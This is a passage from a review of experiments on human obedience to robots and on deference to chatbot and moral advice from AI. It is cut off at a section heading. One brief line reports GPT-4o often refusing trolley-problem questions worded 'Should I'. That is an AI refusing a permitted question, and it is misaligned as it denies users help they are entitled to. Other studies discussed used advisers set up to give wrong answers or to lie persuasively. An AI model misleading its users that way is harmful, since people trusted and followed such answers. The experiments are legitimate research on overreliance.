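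The man in the lab coat had the same researchers' backing, so the gap between 86% and 46% suggests that a human messenger adds to their authority. It does not show how much authority the robot would have had without them. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) varied the machine in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*. Obedience was 46% for the small humanoid, 38% for a disc-shaped robot and 50% for a computer server with lights and sounds. (The humanoid's figure, like the 86% for a human, matches the 2013 experiment and probably comes from it.) They found no effect of the robot's body or of whether people thought it acted autonomously, and suggested that its perceived status as an authority mattered more. People obeyed the server about as often as the humanoid, so they may have been responding mostly to the role the researchers gave the machine.

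An Australian field experiment reduced the researchers' influence by testing passers-by who had not been recruited or briefed. On Sunday afternoons, a two-armed robot stood in front of a building's exit and told people that it was closed and that they should use another one 30 metres away. When the robot only spoke and held a sign, 29 of 37 people (78%) obeyed. When it spread its arms as people approached instead of holding the sign, 29 of 48 (60%) obeyed. The researchers took the lower rate as a hint that aggression does not help, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.08). Obeying also took little effort, and most of those who turned back may have just believed the robot's claim that the exit was closed.

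*A Matter of Height* (2025) separates the robot from the experimenter in a different way. Participants finished a computer task and learned that the experiment was over. While they waited for their credits, a tall or short robot rolled in carrying a tablet with an invitation to fill in a 300-question form. Refusing would not spoil the experiment they had signed up for. But the robot was asking for a favour, so the design measures compliance with a request rather than obedience to an order.

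Being in charge may make a robot less persuasive about facts. The University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* describes an experiment in which a Pepper robot helped 32 people with tasks such as recalling a sequence of items. The robot persuaded them less when the researchers presented it as the experimenter than when they presented it as a peer. These tasks had right answers, so participants were deciding whether to believe the robot. A role that gets people to obey a robot's orders to rename files may not make them trust its memory.

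### Larger and more human-looking robots

The small robots in these experiments look harmless, and people might take a more imposing one more seriously. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) tested this in two experiments. Participants practised spotting military vehicles in blurry radar images until they felt ready for a test, while a coach gave them feedback. The first four times they tried to move on to the test, the coach urged them to keep practising, and the fifth attempt ended the session. The researchers measured how long people continued after first trying to stop.

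| Coach | 60 civilians | 91 US Air Force cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Nao | 9.6 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Modified Roomba vacuum cleaner | 9.8 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Baxter, a humanoid about 6 feet tall | not tested | 7.8 minutes |

How long people continued did not differ significantly between the robots, even though the Roomba scores 0.37 out of 100 on a scale of human-likeness and the Nao scores 46. People did not continue longer for Baxter, although it is as tall as a person. The cadets had learned to follow a chain of command, but they continued no longer for the robots than the civilians had. Half of the civilians saw their coach only on a live video, and they continued for about 12 minutes on average, compared with 16 minutes for those with a coach in the room, a borderline difference (p = 0.054).

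These minutes are an imperfect measure of obedience, because anyone about to take a test has their own reasons to practise, and one of the coach's prods was that their performance "could be improved", which is information rather than an order. But participants regularly saw fabricated scores above the pass mark, and in the last two prods the coach conceded that they were already doing well enough. The researchers had no group that practised without a coach, so they cannot say how much of the eight to eleven minutes was due to the robots' urging.

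Several participants complained that the coach's feedback had not helped them learn. The researchers suggest that this weakened the robots' authority, while social norms protected the human coach's. If they are right, people held the robots to a standard of usefulness that they did not apply to the human.

### Following a robot that has already gone wrong

Robinette and colleagues ran an evacuation experiment to test whether people stop following a robot after it makes mistakes. *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (Schneier, 2016) quotes an account of it. The researchers asked 42 volunteers, mostly college students, to follow a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down. The researchers then staged a fire,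 with smoke in the hallway, and the robot pointed out an escape route. According to this account, people followed it however badly it had performed before. The researchers thought it might have become an "authority figure" in the emergency.

The robot's pointing was an instruction, but also a claim about where the exit was. People who know little about a building may sensibly assume that an emergency robot knows more. Trusting a robot that had just failed to find a conference room as much as one that had gone straight there is harder to defend. Volunteers who did so ignored the robot's record, whereas the card players in Salomons and colleagues' experiment became less willing to follow robots after seeing them make a mistake. However, the volunteers in the emergency experiment were deciding under time pressure. None of them had a human guide who had made the same errors, so the experiment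 does not show that people forgive robots more than they forgive people.

### Electric shocks on a robot's orders

Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, used a milder version of Milgram's procedure. A professor told 20 people to give electric shocks to someone in the next room, and a robot told 20 others to do the same. That person was an actor and received no shocks. Researchers may now repeat the procedure only up to a supposed 150 volts, or ten buttons (Science in Poland, *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*). In each group, 18 people (90%) pressed all ten. The two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth buttons, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth.

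Grzyb and colleagues concluded that it made no difference who gave the orders, but 40 people are too few to show that. If 18 of 20 people obey, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 68% to 99%. The interval for the difference between the two groups runs from roughly 21 percentage points more obedience to the professor to 21 points more to the robot. With 18 people obeying the professor, a standard test (Fisher's exact test) would have found a significant difference only if 11 or fewer had obeyed the robot.

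The low maximum makes any difference between the robot and the professor even harder to detect. In Milgram's first experiment, nobody refused before 300 volts, so a scale that ends at 150 may stop before most people would refuse either authority. The experiment also lacked a group who chose the shock levels themselves, which one of Milgram's variants included. The result is good evidence that a robot can get most people through this procedure, but weak evidence that it does so as well as a professor.

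### Instructions to treat someone unfairly

Four online experiments with about 1,700 people tested orders that were plainly unfair. In the first, 491 people played a human-resources officer who had to recommend a pay cut for a single parent with a two-year-old. After they had named a figure, a supervisor who controlled their appraisals and promotions told them to cut the salary by $4,151, saying that single parents miss more work. The researchers measured weight of advice, which is how far people moved from their own figure toward the supervisor's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. It averaged 0.31 for a human supervisor and 0.24 for an AI. In the last experiment, 320 people believed they were setting a real partner's bonus, and the averages were 0.40 for a human and 0.29 for an AI. These scores are not the proportions of people who obeyed.

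The researchers attributed the difference to how much of a mind people thought the supervisor had. Their follow-up experiments gave mixed support for this. Describing the AI as powerful and able to feel emotions made people credit it with more of a mind, but the average stayed at 0.27. Describing the human as lacking in empathy and foresight cut the average from 0.42 to 0.26, about the same as for an AI. This drop was larger than any gap between the human and AI supervisors in the first and last experiments. But a supervisor who lacks foresight also sounds less competent, so people may have trusted that supervisor's figures less.

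The same problem is worse in the last experiment. Participants could earn up to 20 cents by setting a bonus that matched their partner's performance, and the supervisor presented its instruction as a prediction based on experience or data. Participants who moved the bonus towards the supervisor's 8 cents may have been accepting a prejudiced forecast rather than obeying an order.

Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, found that people also follow an AI supervisor less than a human one when it recommends behaving ethically, so the weaker response to AI may not be moral resistance. They traced this to people worrying less about what an AI supervisor would think of them, and compliance rose when the AI seemed more human. Fear of being judged is normative influence, and Venerina and colleagues' participant also said an AI could not inspire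 it. A supervisor whom nobody fears disappointing will have less power to make people behave either badly or well.

### Trust that the laboratory would prevent harm

People who press a shock button in a university laboratory may assume that the researchers would not let anyone get hurt. This is the main objection to treating Grzyb and colleagues' result as evidence that people will harm others on a robot's orders. Anyone who assumed this was trusting the university's safeguards rather than the robot's judgement, and was right, since nobody received a shock. The objection would also explain why participants obeyed the robot and the professor equally, because the same university was responsible for both. The evacuation volunteers may similarly have doubted that the fire was real.

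Research on human authorities shows that the institution behind an order strongly affects obedience. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* notes that across Milgram's variants, changes to the apparent legitimacy of the science had the strongest effect on obedience. Dolan (2024) reports that people were more willing to follow instructions when they thought doing so would advance neuroscience rather than social science. People who obey because they think the research is worthwhile may still believe that someone will be hurt, and think the research justifies the pain.

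Milgram's participants sweated and trembled, which suggests they were not confident that the learner was safe, although people who were merely unsure might tremble too. In *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, Gonzalez Franco, Slater and colleagues took 40 people through a simulation of Milgram's procedure and found signs of concern for a learner who was only a computer character. People can therefore feel conflicted even when they know the harm is not real, so their distress does not prove that they believe it is.

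Researchers can also make the harm visible. In *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, an experimenter told some participants to shred bugs in a secretly rigged coffee grinder, while others received a reminder that they were free to choose. More people shredded the bugs when they were ordered to. Neuroscience News adds that the participants knew they were responsible for the supposed deaths. This answers part of the objection for human authorities, but killing insects is very different from electrocuting a person, and no robot gave the order.

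The objection applies less to the file-renaming experiments, where participants really lost their own time but nothing else, and to the online experiment with bonuses, where participants believed that a partner would lose money. In both cases, people followed the human more than the machine. The one experiment in which people followed a robot as much as a human is also the one where trust in the laboratory could most easily have hidden a difference.

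People also trust institutions outside the laboratory. A nurse who receives instructions from her hospital's AI system may assume that someone has checked it, much as a participant assumes that an ethics committee has approved the shocks. Her obedience would be reasonable if the hospital does check the system. If it doesn't, her obedience could hurt a patient, whereas the actor in the experiment receives no shocks.

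## Experiments in which a chatbot gives wrong answers

People mostly ask chatbots for answers rather than take orders from them, and they can check or ignore the answers. Several teams have tested how often people do this by having a chatbot give wrong answers. They used wrong answers because a person who agrees with a right one might have reached it alone.

### Reasoning puzzles with an optional chatbot

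In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, quoted by the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5p, but the tempting answer is 10p, which would make the bat £1.10 and the pair £1.20.

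In the first experiment, 121 people worked on the puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o) on each puzzle as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation either way.

Participants with access to the chatbot opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the chatbot's right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. These two figures include puzzles on which they never opened the chat. Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, which they define as "adopting AI outputs with minimal scrutiny".

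The 79.8% figure overstates how many answers the chatbot changed, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) reprints results from a 2023 study by Hagendorff and colleagues of 150 similar puzzles, in which people working alone gave the tempting wrong answer 55% of the time.

Shaw and Nave's figures can be used to estimate roughly how many right answers people lost by consulting the chatbot when it was wrong. Participants opened the chat on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong, and their accuracy across all those puzzles was 14.3 percentage points below that of people without AI. If the chatbot made no difference when they left it closed, they lost about 27 right answers for every 100 times they consulted it and it was wrong. They followed about 80 of those 100 wrong answers, but they would probably have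 got about 53 of those 80 puzzles wrong anyway. The loss is still large, because they would have got only about 46 of the 100 right without help.

Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%. Some increase was justified, because the chatbot was right about half the time and helped people solve about 51% of the puzzles overall, five points more than people without access. But confidence rose more than twice as much as accuracy, and it was not significantly lower among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

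### How reliable a chatbot has to be

People therefore did slightly better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than with no chatbot. To find the point at which access starts to do harm, suppose the chatbot is right on a share *r* of the puzzles and people otherwise behave as they did in the experiment. Their accuracy will be

71.0*r* + 31.5(1 − *r*)

People with chatbot access would match the 45.8% that people scored alone if the chatbot were right on about 36% of the puzzles (*r* = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 0.36), and would score higher if it were right more often. Sampling error alone could put this break-even point anywhere from about 26% to 46%.

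The calculation assumes that people would consult and follow the chatbot just as often if its reliability changed, which they probably wouldn't. If it were right on only 10% of puzzles, some people would notice and stop opening it, which would limit the damage. If it were nearly always right, they might consult it more and check it less, so they would gain more from its right answers but catch fewer of its rare mistakes. The break-even point also depends on the kind of error, because people would catch an absurd answer more easily than one they already found tempting.

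If the chatbot were as reliable as people could expect a real one to be, the bigger problem might be that people rely on it too little. ChatGPT-4 solved 96% of the puzzles in the 2023 study. At that reliability (*r* = 0.96), the formula gives an accuracy of 69%, whereas someone who copied every chatbot answer would score 96%. Most of that gap comes from the puzzles on which people never opened the chat.

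### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In a second experiment, all 485 participants had the chatbot for every puzzle except one, and 228 of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The deadline reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the puzzle without AI, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the others. In the pooled data from all of Shaw and Nave's experiments, the deadline lowered accuracy by 13.5 points on the puzzles where the chatbot was right, exactly as much as on the puzzles without AI. A correct chatbot raised people's scores but did not reduce the effect of the deadline, though Shaw and Nave conclude that it protects people against time pressure.

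The evidence that the chatbot's right answers protected scores from the deadline comes from comparing frequent and occasional users. When the chatbot was right, people who opened the chat at least twice scored 71.3% under the deadline, 8.7 points lower than frequent users with unlimited time. Among people who opened it once or never, the deadline lowered scores by 17.5 points. But participants chose how often to open the chat, and frequent users trusted AI more and enjoyed effortful thinking less, so access to right answers may not be the only reason for the difference.

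The third experiment tested whether people would examine the answers more carefully if they had a reason to. Of 450 online participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They overrode 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers and followed 92.2% of its right ones, compared with 20.0% and 87.6% in the control group. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong answers was about 35 points, against about 8 in the control group, so they were better at telling the answers apart and not just more resistant to advice.

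Their unaided work improved by almost exactly as much, however. On the one puzzle without AI, accuracy rose by 22 points, and the override rate for wrong answers also rose by 22 points. People who work harder at a puzzle are more likely to solve it and so to recognise a wrong answer, whether or not they have become warier of AI. The same break-even calculation shows how this changes the value of access:

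| | Accuracy without AI | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, control | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

Wrong advice can lower scores more among people who do well alone. People given payment and feedback did no better with a chatbot that was right half the time (63.3%) than without it (64.2%). Wrong answers lowered their scores by 18.7 points relative to working alone, compared with 11.7 points in the control group. That difference is within the margin of error, because each person solved only one puzzle without AI, but it gives no sign that wrong answers did less harm with payment and feedback. Shaw and Nave introduced the two together, so their experiment cannot show which one mattered.

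### Who resisted the wrong answers

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of following wrong answers. In the first experiment, the odds of following one were about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust, and about three quarters lower for each additional standard deviation of fluid intelligence, measured with a two-minute reasoning test. People who enjoy effortful thinking (those with a high need for cognition) did better when the chatbot was wrong, apparently because they consulted it less. Once they had opened the chat, they were not reliably less likely to follow a wrong answer. In the time-pressure experiment, only trust predicted whether people followed the chatbot, but in the pooled data all three traits were related to how much its errors hurt people's performance.

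Participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so following the chatbot may have increased their trust, just as trust may have led them to follow it. The link with intelligence may also have little to do with independence. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) reports criticism that the Cognitive Reflection Test largely measures numerical or other cognitive ability rather than a habit of reflection. If so, many of the people who overrode the chatbot may just have been good enough at arithmetic to see that it was wrong.

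### Cognitive surrender and ordinary use of a tool

Shaw and Nave contrast cognitive surrender with cognitive offloading, in which people give part of a task to a tool but still think the problem through. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave gives the example of a calculator, which does a sum "while human reasoning stays in charge". In cognitive surrender, the AI makes the decision and the person adopts it "without recognizing the transfer has occurred".

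The experiments did not directly observe the difference between surrender and offloading. Shaw and Nave took the cases in which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, and sorted them by outcome. They counted following the chatbot as surrender (73.2% of cases) and overriding it with the right answer as offloading (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. This measure counts people as surrendering even if they worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing, and as offloading even if they glanced at its answer, ignored it and did all the thinking themselves.

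A lack of checking does not distinguish the two either, since few people check a calculator. But someone using a calculator has already worked out which calculation will answer the question, and calculators almost never get one wrong. Someone who pastes a whole puzzle into a chatbot also lets it choose the method, and may not know what a sensible answer would look like.

Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when a system is statistically more accurate than its user. The term therefore describes how someone reached an answer, without implying that they were wrong to reach it that way. On Gerald Dworkin's account of autonomy, it would matter whether the person would, on reflection, endorse deferring to the system, which is hard to do if, as Nave says, they haven't noticed that they are deferring.

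Shaw and Nave go further and describe AI as a third system of thought, alongside the fast intuition and slow deliberation that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous. Their results don't require a third system, because accuracy would also rise and fall with the quality of the advice if people were consulting a trusted colleague or a textbook's answer key. The experiments included neither for comparison.

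### Film questions and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave scored answers only as right or wrong, so they could not tell whether a chatbot makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always leave the answer blank or write that they didn't know.

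The AI was Step 3.5 Flash, a model that nearly always got these questions wrong. In Study 1a, participants could query it live, but it failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. The later experiments showed one of three stored answers to each question, picked at random. Participants chose whether to see it, except in Study 4, where it appeared automatically. In some groups, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for suspending judgement.

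| Experiment | Money at stake | Suspended judgement, without AI | With AI | Correct, without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | No | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| Study 1b | No | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
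| Study 4, unrequested advice | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, unrequested advice | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 2, average confidence without money at stake rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when people had access to the AI. The share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%, while the share of wrong answers rose from 55% to 89%. Slightly less than half of the increase in wrong answers came from people who would otherwise have suspended judgement, and the rest came from people who would otherwise have been right.

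The 10% who were still correct may not have been thinking for themselves. Two of the 18 stored answers, a green turtle and a football team in white, match answers that Marcoccia and colleagues accepted as correct. Someone who copied every suggestion could therefore expect to score up to 11%.

Unrequested advice had much the same effect as advice people had asked for. This matters because search engines now often show AI answers unprompted. But participants who had a choice and no money at stake requested advice on more than five of the six questions, so showing it automatically added little.

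### The effect of money, and a prediction that failed

Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile only if a participant was more than 50% sure. The payments made participants somewhat more careful. In Study 3, where a reminder of the payments appeared with every question, participants requested advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and more of them gave correct answers or suspended judgement. Even so, with 16% of answers right and 76% wrong, participants with AI would have lost an average of 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without it.

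Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people suspend judgement more often, but that access to AI would weaken this effect. They found no significant weakening in any of the three experiments that tested it. In Study 3, money raised the rate of suspended judgement by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it. The data are too imprecise to support their conclusion that AI and money acted "largely independently". The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from an effect about 11 points smaller with AI to one 5 points larger, so AI could have weakened the effect of money considerably. Money still significantly raised the rate among people with AI, so AI did not remove the effect.

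The result also depends on how the effect is measured. In Study 3, money multiplied the odds of suspending judgement by about 1.5 without AI and by nearly 5 with it, because the rate with AI started so low. By that measure, money had a larger effect when AI was available, the opposite of the prediction. In Studies 3 and 4, money increased the share of correct answers only among people who had AI advice. The most likely reason is that money led them to ignore more of the AI's wrong suggestions.

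### Was it reasonable to follow the chatbot?

The main objection to calling any of this a failure of judgement is that participants had good reason to expect a capable adviser. Marcoccia and colleagues designed their experiments to answer it. They argue that, because the AI was nearly always wrong, the drop in suspended judgement "cannot be read as sensible delegation to a reliable tool".

But participants didn't know the AI was unreliable, and the objection depends on whether they had reason to think so. They never saw the model's name or learned whether its answers were right. When the researchers put the same questions to leading chatbots in July 2026, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave acceptable answers to five of the six. Participants who had used such chatbots could reasonably have expected good answers here too. Without AI, participants were about 30% confident in their answers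 and right 28% of the time, so on average their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. Someone who is 30% sure of her own answer and expects the AI to be right five times in six should take the AI's answer.

The same reasoning explains why people stopped saying "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the confidence people need before they commit themselves. But their participants also became much more confident, so they may have kept the same standard and believed they now met it. The experiments did not measure the standard separately.

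The same objection applies to Shaw and Nave's first two experiments. Their participants had no feedback, and ChatGPT-4 had solved 96% of similar puzzles when people solved 38%, so following a chatbot by default was sensible on both the pre-emption and total evidence views. This defence is weaker for the puzzles than for the film questions, because anyone can test a puzzle answer in seconds. For example, adding a 10p ball to a £1.10 bat shows that 10p is wrong. But people who expect 4 errors in 100 answers would expect to catch at most four by checking them all, and a participant with nothing to gain might decide not to bother. Liel and Zalmanson's image sorters had less reason to rely on the AI's answers, because they had nothing to work out.

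Payment and feedback make the test better, because participants could lose money by trusting the chatbot and could discover that it was often wrong. They still followed 58% of its wrong answers. But this rate includes answers they saw before any feedback, and each person had access to the chatbot for only six puzzles, so many had little chance to learn how unreliable it was.

### An adviser that has already been wrong four times

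In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, released in November, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people much clearer evidence of unreliability. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser in short online chats. The instructions warned that the adviser "may not always be correct". In the first four chats, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched answers.

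In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each chat with an adviser. On the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about, they switched answers 95% of the time if the adviser had been right in all four earlier chats and 61% of the time if it had been wrong in all four. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance because they were so unsure.

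Chatbots' general reliability can't easily justify the 61%. Suppose a student expects a chatbot to be right 90% of the time. The chance of four errors in a row is then 1 in 10,000. If she had also allowed a 1% chance that this particular chatbot was always wrong, four errors should make her about 99% sure that it was. With only two options, she would do best to choose the answer it argued against.

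The adviser's bad record had more effect when people had relevant knowledge of their own. In a later experiment, the fifth question was the one each student had earlier answered correctly with the most confidence. After giving four wrong answers, with feedback, the adviser persuaded 21% of students to give up their correct answer, compared with 67% after four right answers. The 21% was not significantly above the roughly 3% expected by chance, but the group was too small to rule out a real effect.

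Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference to whether students switched. On questions they felt unsure about, 89% switched after four wrong answers and 90% after four right ones. On questions they had been confidently right about, 48% and 38% did. These students' initial trust may have been reasonable, but they could not look up the answers, so most had no good way to discover that the adviser was unreliable. Jones and colleagues point out that people outside the laboratory often lack prompt feedback too, because they tend to ask chatbots about things they don't already know.

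Many of the students who switched did more than defer to the AI, and may have changed their minds because its reasons seemed good. The researchers had told it to argue as persuasively as it could and allowed it to lie. In the later experiment, some students saw only a one-line statement of the AI's answer, with no argument. On the final question, 17% of them switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation with the AI. In data pooled from all four experiments, people who were about 50% sure of their answer were almost as easy to persuade of a falsehood as of the truth. Among people who were 90% sure, the AI was about 17 percentage points less persuasive when it argued for a falsehood than when it argued for the truth.

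Ordinary assistants aren't instructed to mislead their users, so these persuasion rates are a poor guide to everyday use. But people also accept answers from chatbots that have no such instructions. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes earlier research in which people using an AI search tool to research products tended to accept the first answer they got, even on hard tasks where it was often wrong. It also cites a study in which people answering medical questions checked facts less and gave worse answers when they had access to AI.

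## Moral advice from AI: the argument and the experiments

Moral questions, such as whether to break a promise, have no answer key, unlike the puzzles and film questions. Many philosophers also think there is something wrong with taking someone else's word on a moral question, even if the answer is right.

### Why deferring on moral questions seems worse

In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) imagines someone wondering whether it is permissible to eat meat. It seems fine for her to take a friend's word that animals can suffer, but odder for her to take the friend's word that eating them is wrong without asking why.

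Hills argues that distrust of moral deference does not come from a belief that there is no moral knowledge for the friend to pass on. People who believed this, she says, should stop making moral judgements altogether, whereas people who distrust deference want to make the judgements themselves. She thinks the problem is that deference leaves out moral understanding, which means grasping why something is right or wrong. She treats this understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why breaking a promise is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, and reach the right answer in a similar but not identical case. People develop these abilities through practice, much as they learn to swim, so they can seldom acquire them by being told the answer.

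Hills also thinks understanding affects the moral worth of people's actions. Kant's shopkeeper, who gives the right change out of self-interest, does the right thing for the wrong reason. Hills says something similar of a well-meaning shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right. Julia Markovits objects that a patient who takes a medicine because her doctor recommends it acts for a perfectly good reason. Hills answers that the doctor has an expertise the patient lacks, and that a moral adviser's action can likewise have a worth that the follower's does not. For Raz and Zagzebski, deference depends largely on who is more likely to be right, but Hills's argument applies even to an adviser who is never wrong.

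In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), Sarah McGrath argued that if there are moral facts that are hard to discover, some people should be better at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to a geographer. But good moral advisers are hard to identify. Anyone can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather, but to check a moral adviser's record, a person has to decide for herself which of its past verdicts were right. If she can do that, she has less need of an adviser. Lange's argument for deferring to AI relied on proven accuracy, which is much harder to establish for moral questions.

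Hills doesn't think this difficulty fully explains the puzzle, because a person needs only an adviser who is right about the question at hand, and the amount of moral disagreement gives them as much reason to doubt their own judgement as anyone else's.

### When deferring is the responsible choice

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) denies that moral deference is a special problem. In one example, a couple wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for their wedding. They would gain from thinking it fair, so they ask a friend whose judgement they trust. In another, a girl suspects that her friends' pranks on a new classmate amount to bullying, and worries that she is making excuses for them. People can know they are biased without knowing how far to correct for it, so it can be sensible to rely on someone with nothing at stake.

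Some people are also better at particular moral judgements. Sliwa compares recognising unfairness to reading X-rays, a skill that takes practice on many cases. Hills discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but often fails to recognise it. Jones thinks he should take the word of the women he lives with, even when he can't see their reasons. *Moral Deference* goes further and argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, and that this duty sometimes requires deferring to a better judge.

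Hills accepts much of this. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one shouldn't copy him. Similarly, people with poor moral judgement may do best to follow someone else's, even though this falls short of the ideal. Sliwa agrees that some moral deference is disturbing, such as when a man phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save a drowning child, but she thinks the disturbing part is that he needs to ask. They disagree mainly about adults with ordinary judgement who could work out the answer but would rather ask.

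Sliwa's argument from bias partly applies to chatbots. A chatbot bears none of the cost of the wedding, but if it tends to agree with its users, it will repeat the couple's bias and make it look like an independent opinion. Her argument from skill is harder to apply. Peter has good reason to think that the women he lives with have experience he lacks, but a user can't easily tell whether a chatbot has a comparable advantage.

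### Advisers that ask questions

An AI adviser could avoid some of these problems by giving no verdicts. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, cite proposals by Lara and Deckers and by Volkman and Gabriels for systems that hold a Socratic dialogue with the user. Suppose a man has agreed to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. Such a system might ask how he would feel if his uncle had backed out to buy a cheaper one, or whether it would matter if the buyer were a stranger. To reply, he has to explain himself and compare similar cases, which are abilities on Hills's list. He also doesn't need to know whether the system is a moral expert, because he can see for himself whether a question has exposed something he overlooked.

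Questions can still steer people. A system that asked only about the uncle's feelings, and never about the seller's need for money, would favour one answer without stating it. Questions may also do little to help someone like Peter, who sometimes can't see the relevant reasons even when people point them out. And someone who wants to be rid of a hard decision may go to a chatbot that will make it for them. The experiments described below all used advisers that gave verdicts, so they can't show whether questioning works better.

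### Contradictory advice about the trolley problem

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment, which is now mainly of historical interest. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it in several wordings whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers both for and against. They then showed each American participant one of these answers, attributing it either to ChatGPT or to "a moral advisor".

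Participants judged one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, someone can stop it by pushing a stranger off a bridge. Most people normally reject pushing the stranger, but the advice reversed the majority view.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, repeated the bridge version with 1,269 people. This time, some participants saw the recommendation without any supporting argument. These are the shares who said that pushing the stranger was right:

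| Adviser | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, "moral advisor" | 72% | 17% | 55 points |
| 2023, ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| Repeat with argument, "moral advisor" | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Repeat with argument, ChatGPT | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| Repeat without argument, "moral advisor" | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| Repeat without argument, ChatGPT | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

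Krügel and colleagues concluded from the first experiment that it made almost no difference whether people knew the advice came from ChatGPT. That conclusion is too strong for the bridge version, where the "moral advisor" had more influence than ChatGPT in all three comparisons. The difference in 2023 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). ChatGPT clearly influenced people, but probably somewhat less than the "moral advisor" did.

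In the 2023 experiment, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. That figure alone doesn't show that they misjudged its influence. The 38-point gap for ChatGPT means that at least 38% of people would have followed its advice whichever verdict it recommended. But each of them would presumably have given one of the two verdicts anyway, so the advice may have changed the answers of only about half of them, or 19% of participants, which is close to the 20% who admitted that it might have.

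The better evidence is that when people imagined what they would have decided alone, their answers still leaned towards the advice they had seen. If they had correctly discounted the advice, their answers would have been the same whichever advice they got.

The size of the effect is less certain, because Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of their 1,851 recruits who could later say correctly who had advised them and what the advice was. People who rejected the advice may have been more likely to misremember it, and excluding them would then have made the advice look more persuasive than it was.

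Chatbots' answers have changed since then, but they can still depend on how the question is worded. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) found that GPT-4o often refused to answer the trolley problem when the question began "Should I". When asked whether the sacrifice was morally permissible, it gave the utilitarian answer, yes, 99% of the time.

### Convinced by the reasons, or deferring?

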